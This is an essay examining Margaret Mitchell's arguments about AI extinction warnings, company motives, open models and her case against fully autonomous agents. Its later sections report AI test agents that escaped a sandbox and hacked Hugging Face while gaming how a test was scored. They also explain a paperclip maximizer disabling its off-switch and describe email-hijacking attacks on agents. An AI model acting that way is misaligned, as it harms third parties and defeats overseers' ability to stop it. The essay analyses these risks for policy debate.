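The second has aged badly. A version of it was prominent, and perhaps common, at Hugging Face in 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf thought current systems were unlikely to make scientific breakthroughs. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer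 the most important result of the year in his field "for now".

The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, each quantity has one product for every way of picking a single entry from each row and column, which comes to about 2.4 quintillion products for a 20 by 20 table. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so the work grows only about as fast as the cube of the table's width. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial.

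Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically. Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, however plausible it looks to a reader, which bears on the idea of the stochastic parrot. By December 2026 it was no longer reasonable to treat AI's power in general as mostly hype. That also weakens the first step of the power claim, because a warning doesn't mislead people if it makes a product look only as powerful as it is. Mitchell may well have been right about particular boasts in 2023, and a company can still exaggerate what a particular product does.

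The premise that AGI is ill defined still holds, because no proof can settle what a word means. Someone who defines AGI by profit would check OpenAI's accounts, and someone who defines it by valuable work would check which jobs people still do. A theorem about permanents is little evidence under either definition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

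But the vague definition of AGI is no reason to dismiss warnings of extinction. A system that could design a pathogen would be dangerous whether or not it counted as AGI, and the extinction statement did not mention AGI.

### Motive, history and who gives the warnings

A company's interest is a reason to give its warnings less weight, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A roofer who says your roof leaks has something to sell, and you would check the roof to see whether he is right. It also helps to ask what people with less to gain believe.

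*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. He and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, signed the extinction statement, as did many professors with no stake in an AI company. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Academics can also gain attention and grants from alarming forecasts, but these rewards are much smaller than shares in a company about to go public.

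The worry is also older than the companies. Alexander found Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The companies therefore cannot have invented the fear to sell their products, but sincere believers may have founded several of them, and the belief may have helped them attract money and staff.

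Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In an interview shortly before his board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". His essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) specified no danger beyond changes in the labour market. If the warnings sold products, he had good reason to keep giving them. A cynic could answer that they had already served their purpose by attracting early support, and that by then he had more to fear from regulators.

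Most heads of the largest technology companies have consistently played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear of extinction were good for the whole industry, these men should have been spreading it. The warnings came mainly from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they may still have helped those companies. This record is strong evidence against a Big Tech conspiracy, but weaker evidence against Mitchell's claim, which in Perrigo's summary was about the companies that promote talk of extinction.

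Some companies now benefit from Mitchell's side of the argument. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reported that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the story that safety worries are a corporate "psyop", to persuade the public that AI is best left unregulated. Mitchell wants more regulation, so she does not share the campaign's aim. But anyone who rejects extinction warnings merely because they are useful to some companies would have to reject the power claim for the same reason.

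### What the companies asked for, and what they got

If the reconstructed steps about guardians and rules are right, a company that warns of extinction should ask for demanding rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. But in 2024 OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic is a harder case because it asks for regulation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack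 or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards for them. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

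Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes him as saying that the draft left out some of what the company would eventually like to see in law. By December, Amodei was again asking Congress to regulate every frontier AI company. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) noted that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

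The draft is poor evidence for the theory that companies use fear to win rules only they can afford, because evaluators who certify themselves and compete on price would be cheap for everyone. It better supports a simpler version of the power claim, that a company's interests shape the remedy it proposes even when its fear is sincere. Mitchell would have a particular reason to dislike this remedy, because it would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are close to the documentation and testing she recommended to Congress. It would leave civil-rights and child-safety laws alone, but a model that led to wrongful arrests would never meet its conditions for being blocked.

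A reputation for safety had already proved little protection in June. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. The government would hardly have done this to a firm it regarded as AI's natural guardian. The order may also help to explain the draft. Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted, and such a company would want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), which describes the episode, argues that Washington now licenses models in practice. If so, large firms with lawyers and lobbyists will still probably cope best, whether or not any of them planned it.

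### Hugging Face and open models

Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, also has a stake in the debate, since it would lose if governments restricted open models, which anyone can download and run. Its investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns *TIME*, as the magazine disclosed when it interviewed her.

In that interview she agreed that malicious people can do harm with open software but doubted that there was "a net harm from bad actors". She said they would misuse closed systems too, and that some of the most effective attacks had involved closed systems because so many people use them. People constantly look for security holes in open systems and fix them. Someone running an open model on a small computer still needs another service, such as a social media platform, to reach a large audience, so she wanted safeguards to focus on distribution.

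She has an interest in her answer, as Anthropic has in its warnings, but that does not make either claim wrong. The argument about distribution works well for propaganda, which does little harm until many people see it. It is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker with an internet connection can reach a victim without a platform's help. Repairs also offer limited reassurance, because a company can close the account of someone who misuses a closed model, but nobody can recall a copy of an open model from a criminal's computer.

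On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

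That is evidence against the reassuring part of her 2023 answer, since cheap open models evidently help some attackers. It does not settle whether open models do more harm than good. Some of the attackers used resold access instead of open models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed. Defenders, researchers and small companies also use open models, and a ban would leave them more dependent on the few companies whose power Mitchell wants to limit. To defend her position now, she would have to weigh those benefits against the attacks, and separately consider any future model that could help someone cause a disaster too large for good security practice to contain.

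## Her case against fully autonomous agents and whether her emphasis has shifted

In February 2025, Mitchell and her Hugging Face colleagues Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as they hand more control to a system, and that developers should never hand over all of it. Safety researchers had already studied this danger, the loss of human control over AI, for years.

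### Five levels of control

Mitchell and her co-authors define AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action can have different results. Given a goal, an agent divides it into smaller tasks and carries them out without asking a person at each step. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with five levels adapted from the post in which Hugging Face introduced smolagents, its library for building agents.

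| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer has written | How each function works | When it runs |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to it | What the program does | How it does it |
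| Multi-step agent | Chooses the next step and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

To find out what changes from level to level, they collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They identified 14 recurring values and judged how increasing autonomy affects each one.

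They judged that risk grows with autonomy for nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. An agent that needs less guidance can do more for a blind user, for example, but it can also replace a worker. Seven of the 14 values also carry some risk at every level of autonomy, because the underlying model already gets facts wrong or repeats the biases in its training data. A table in the appendix reverses the main text on two values, listing equity among those whose risk simply grows and humanlikeness among the mixed ones.

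Security risks grow with each level of autonomy. Suppose a manager uses an AI system to deal with her email. A simple processor summarizes a message she pastes in and has no access to anything else. A router decides whether an incoming message goes to the calendar or the archive, which creates more points of access, but the developer can monitor all of them. At the tool-call level, the model writes its own search terms and could send a client's confidential name to a search engine. A multi-step agent decides which messages to open and what to do with them, so a stranger can send it instructions to forward a contract, an attack security researchers call hijacking. The developer can still prevent the leak by leaving out the forwarding function or blocking outside addresses. A fully autonomous agent could write a forwarding function itself. Mitchell and her co-authors single out this level because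 developers control the code available to an agent at the other four, and so can prevent breaches in advance.

### Paperclips and false alarms

They worried most about safety, warning that operations that seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways. Mitchell gave an example in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people already used agents to post on social media, and others to read and summarize email. An agent that did both could publish what a friend had written in confidence, along with plausible invented details.

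The paper compares such combinations to "Instrumental Convergence and the classic paperclip maximizer problem". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to take some of the same intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal. Suppose a system whose goal is to make paperclips makes 100 a day and has ten days left, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off after day five. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 750 paperclips, the average of 1,000 and 500. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it will make 900. Disabling the switch isn't part of the goal, but it helps the system make more paperclips, and it would help a system that makes vaccines in the same way. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with most goals. The paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the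 philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an extreme case in which a superintelligent machine with no other goal turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including the people on it.

The comparison is only partly apt. In Mitchell's email example, two harmless functions accidentally cause harm when combined, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to publish anyone's secrets. In instrumental convergence, the harmful step serves the goal, so a capable system will look for another route if someone blocks the first one. Developers can catch many accidents by testing combinations of tools, but a system that works around obstacles needs much stronger constraints. Mitchell and her co-authors recognize this possibility when they warn that an agent might design a process that overrides a guardrail.

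They wrote that if anyone builds AGI, "humans should always maintain some level of control". Many safety researchers would agree, although some describe the stakes differently. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?*, said that continuing to build agents in the current way was playing "Russian roulette with humanity". The Hugging Face paper puts loss of life among the gravest risks but makes no argument about extinction.

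"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" takes its historical evidence from nuclear weapons. In 1980 computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another. This is a good reason to have a person check before any irreversible step, but it is weaker evidence against fully autonomous agents in particular, because the computers wrote no code and made no plans. If a model had chosen between launching missiles and doing nothing, it would have been a router, the second-lowest level on the paper's scale of autonomy. The scale measures how much of its own behaviour a system determines, but danger also depends on what people have connected the system to.

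### What makes an agent fully autonomous

Mitchell and her co-authors base the paper's main claim on a review of literature and products. They did not run an experiment that gave the same task to agents at different levels of autonomy and counted the harmful actions. Part of their result follows from their definitions. If people give up more control at each level, the risks that people cannot control are bound to rise. An experiment would have to establish how steeply those risks rise and whether greater accuracy can offset the increase.

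They also applied a stricter standard to benefits than to harms. They found "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, yet their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems as benefits of such agents. These benefits are speculative, but so are many of the harms listed beside them. In the same appendix, they describe the safety risks of multi-step agents as "impossible to predict or prevent", although they recommend semi-autonomous systems as having a better balance of benefits and risks. Taken literally, that description would also rule out multi-step agents, which are one level below full autonomy.

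A more serious difficulty is that the scale gives its top rating to any agent that writes and runs new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, observed that companies sell agents less as systems that know things than as systems that build things, by producing software that acts in the world. A student whose assistant writes and runs a program to sort her holiday photos has not endangered anyone. The introduction to the paper that presents the scale defines a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and most of the argument depends on that qualification.

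Mitchell drew the distinction herself in her interview with the Institute for Security and Technology that May. She said a fully autonomous agent could still work inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, code libraries and websites a program can reach. She saw the highest risk in agents with no sandbox and no other human constraints. That position is easier to defend than the paper's title. It also allows for her employer's products, such as smolagents, which she said in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell* "uses the sandbox approach".

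She did not think sandboxes were "bulletproof". Models sometimes call functions that don't exist, she explained, and attackers then create functions with those names to get in. She wanted more research on how to certify that an agent's environment is secure.

In July 2025, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, using a different definition. They distinguish systems that achieve the objectives people set, systems that also adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent building the website a user asked for would not qualify, however much code it ran.

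Their first argument is existential threat and their third is bias and systemic prejudice, so their case combines the main concerns of AI safety and AI ethics. They cite the Hugging Face paper for the claim that risk rises with autonomy. Their dividing line has a similar weakness, though, because they concede that autonomous weapons that merely adapt to their environment would be enough of an existential threat without responsible human oversight.

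### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system designing and carrying out such an attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an internal tool and that 700 agents took part in the break-in.

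Early reports said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. Either way, nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and the attack was a step towards doing well on the test. The attack is therefore a much closer match for instrumental convergence than an agent leaking email by accident.

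The case also shows how the two definitions of full autonomy differ. People set the agents' objective, so it is doubtful that the agents were fully autonomous in Adewumi and colleagues' sense. They did run code beyond the constraints OpenAI meant to impose, which is what Mitchell and her co-authors had warned about. But OpenAI had not chosen to build unconstrained agents. It ran them in a closed test environment, and they found a way out. An agent that can write code can also search for weaknesses in whatever confines it, so a sandbox alone doesn't establish that it is safe. The paper's cruder test, whether a system writes and runs its own code, therefore deserves more weight than the student's photo program suggests.

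Many people took the break-in as confirmation that companies could lose control of their AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued this in Fortune (2026), writing that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent such behaviour. Max Tegmark called the agents a "canary in the coal mine" on Democracy Now!. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) described an early example of a system that had "gone rogue", since no human knew of the attack or approved it. But it added that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the company could still switch them off.

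Critics of the word "rogue" blame OpenAI. Nguyen and her co-authors list missed chances to stop the agents. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission but did not shut it down. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. A more serious alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the work two days later. The break-in began around 10 July. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and found one version still running on 29 July. Nguyen and her co-authors see no evidence that the agents were beyond control, and want investigators to start with the managers' decisions.

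Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a sharper charge in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, applying the power claim to an actual incident. She called talk of autonomy and intent "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape responsibility while presenting its models as extremely powerful. The framing has not protected the company from scrutiny, since a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have all opened inquiries. Models that can break into a major technology company are also powerful, regardless of who benefits from describing them that way.

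The two readings are compatible. The company can be to blame for ignoring the alerts, and its agents can still be dangerous. The list of missed alerts strengthens the case for worrying about control, because the company could have stopped its agents and for weeks did not. The monitoring worked, but human oversight, the remedy in Mitchell's paper, failed because the people who received the alerts let the test continue.

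Her paper also doubts that AI agents have beliefs, desires or intentions, so it prefers the word "autonomy" to "agency". Control is still a concern on this account, because agents can exceed their limits without deciding to rebel, and the people who built and ran them remain answerable.

Searches of news and commentary turn up no statement by Mitchell about the break-in, though she may have discussed it on social media. Her employer's chief executive responded by calling for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

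### A shift or the same concern

Mitchell was worried about dangerous systems long before 2025. The Stochastic Parrots paper, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and warned of "extreme harms". The passage is a limited precedent for the agents paper. It concerned systems that imitate people, whether or not anyone can control them, and it only asked developers to understand the effects of such work, whereas the agents paper tells them to stop, at least at the highest level of autonomy.

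She had also discussed existential risk with legislators before the agents paper. *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, gave more detail about the 2015 realization she had described to Olson. She had shown her system photographs of an explosion at an English oil depot that wounded dozens of people, and it generated a comment about how great the scene was, because its training data was full of cheerful captions. She also described a model that might cause "world-wide existential harm" by activating weapons while producing false explanations that it had not. She wrote that people disagreed about whether such risks or current harms should come first, but that "the solutions are largely the same".

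Her solution was a science of training data. Researchers would vary a model's training data under controlled conditions, observe how its output changes, and repeat the tests as models grow, so that they could predict dangerous behaviour before release. This could work well for behaviour that models copy from examples, such as slurs or instructions for making bombs. It is less promising for strategies that a model discovers through trial and error while being rewarded for good scores, because the data may contain no examples of them. She acknowledged a dispute over whether models can do things that have no counterpart in their training data, but treated it as a minor point, although it is a major one for the risk of losing control of AI.

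Her estimate of what AI can do has changed. In 2023 Perrigo placed her among those who think AI is less powerful than many people claim. She told the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025 that she had begun studying agents on the assumption that they were "just hype", and had come to see them as "a significant step forward". According to Salvaggio's summary in *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (2026), a post she published that year clarified that ChatGPT and Claude were never stochastic parrots. She still holds that language models don't take part in the experiences they describe, and wrote that a model can tell you how much it loves camping although it has never been.

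She remained critical of AGI as a goal, making her "snake oil" remark four months after the agents paper. The paper does not withdraw either of her objections to extinction warnings. She had come to take loss of control more seriously as a practical problem, but still distrusted the people who spoke about it most.

Her Senate testimony weakens the diversion claim, because if the solutions are largely the same, time that legislators spend on extinction can also help people AI already harms.
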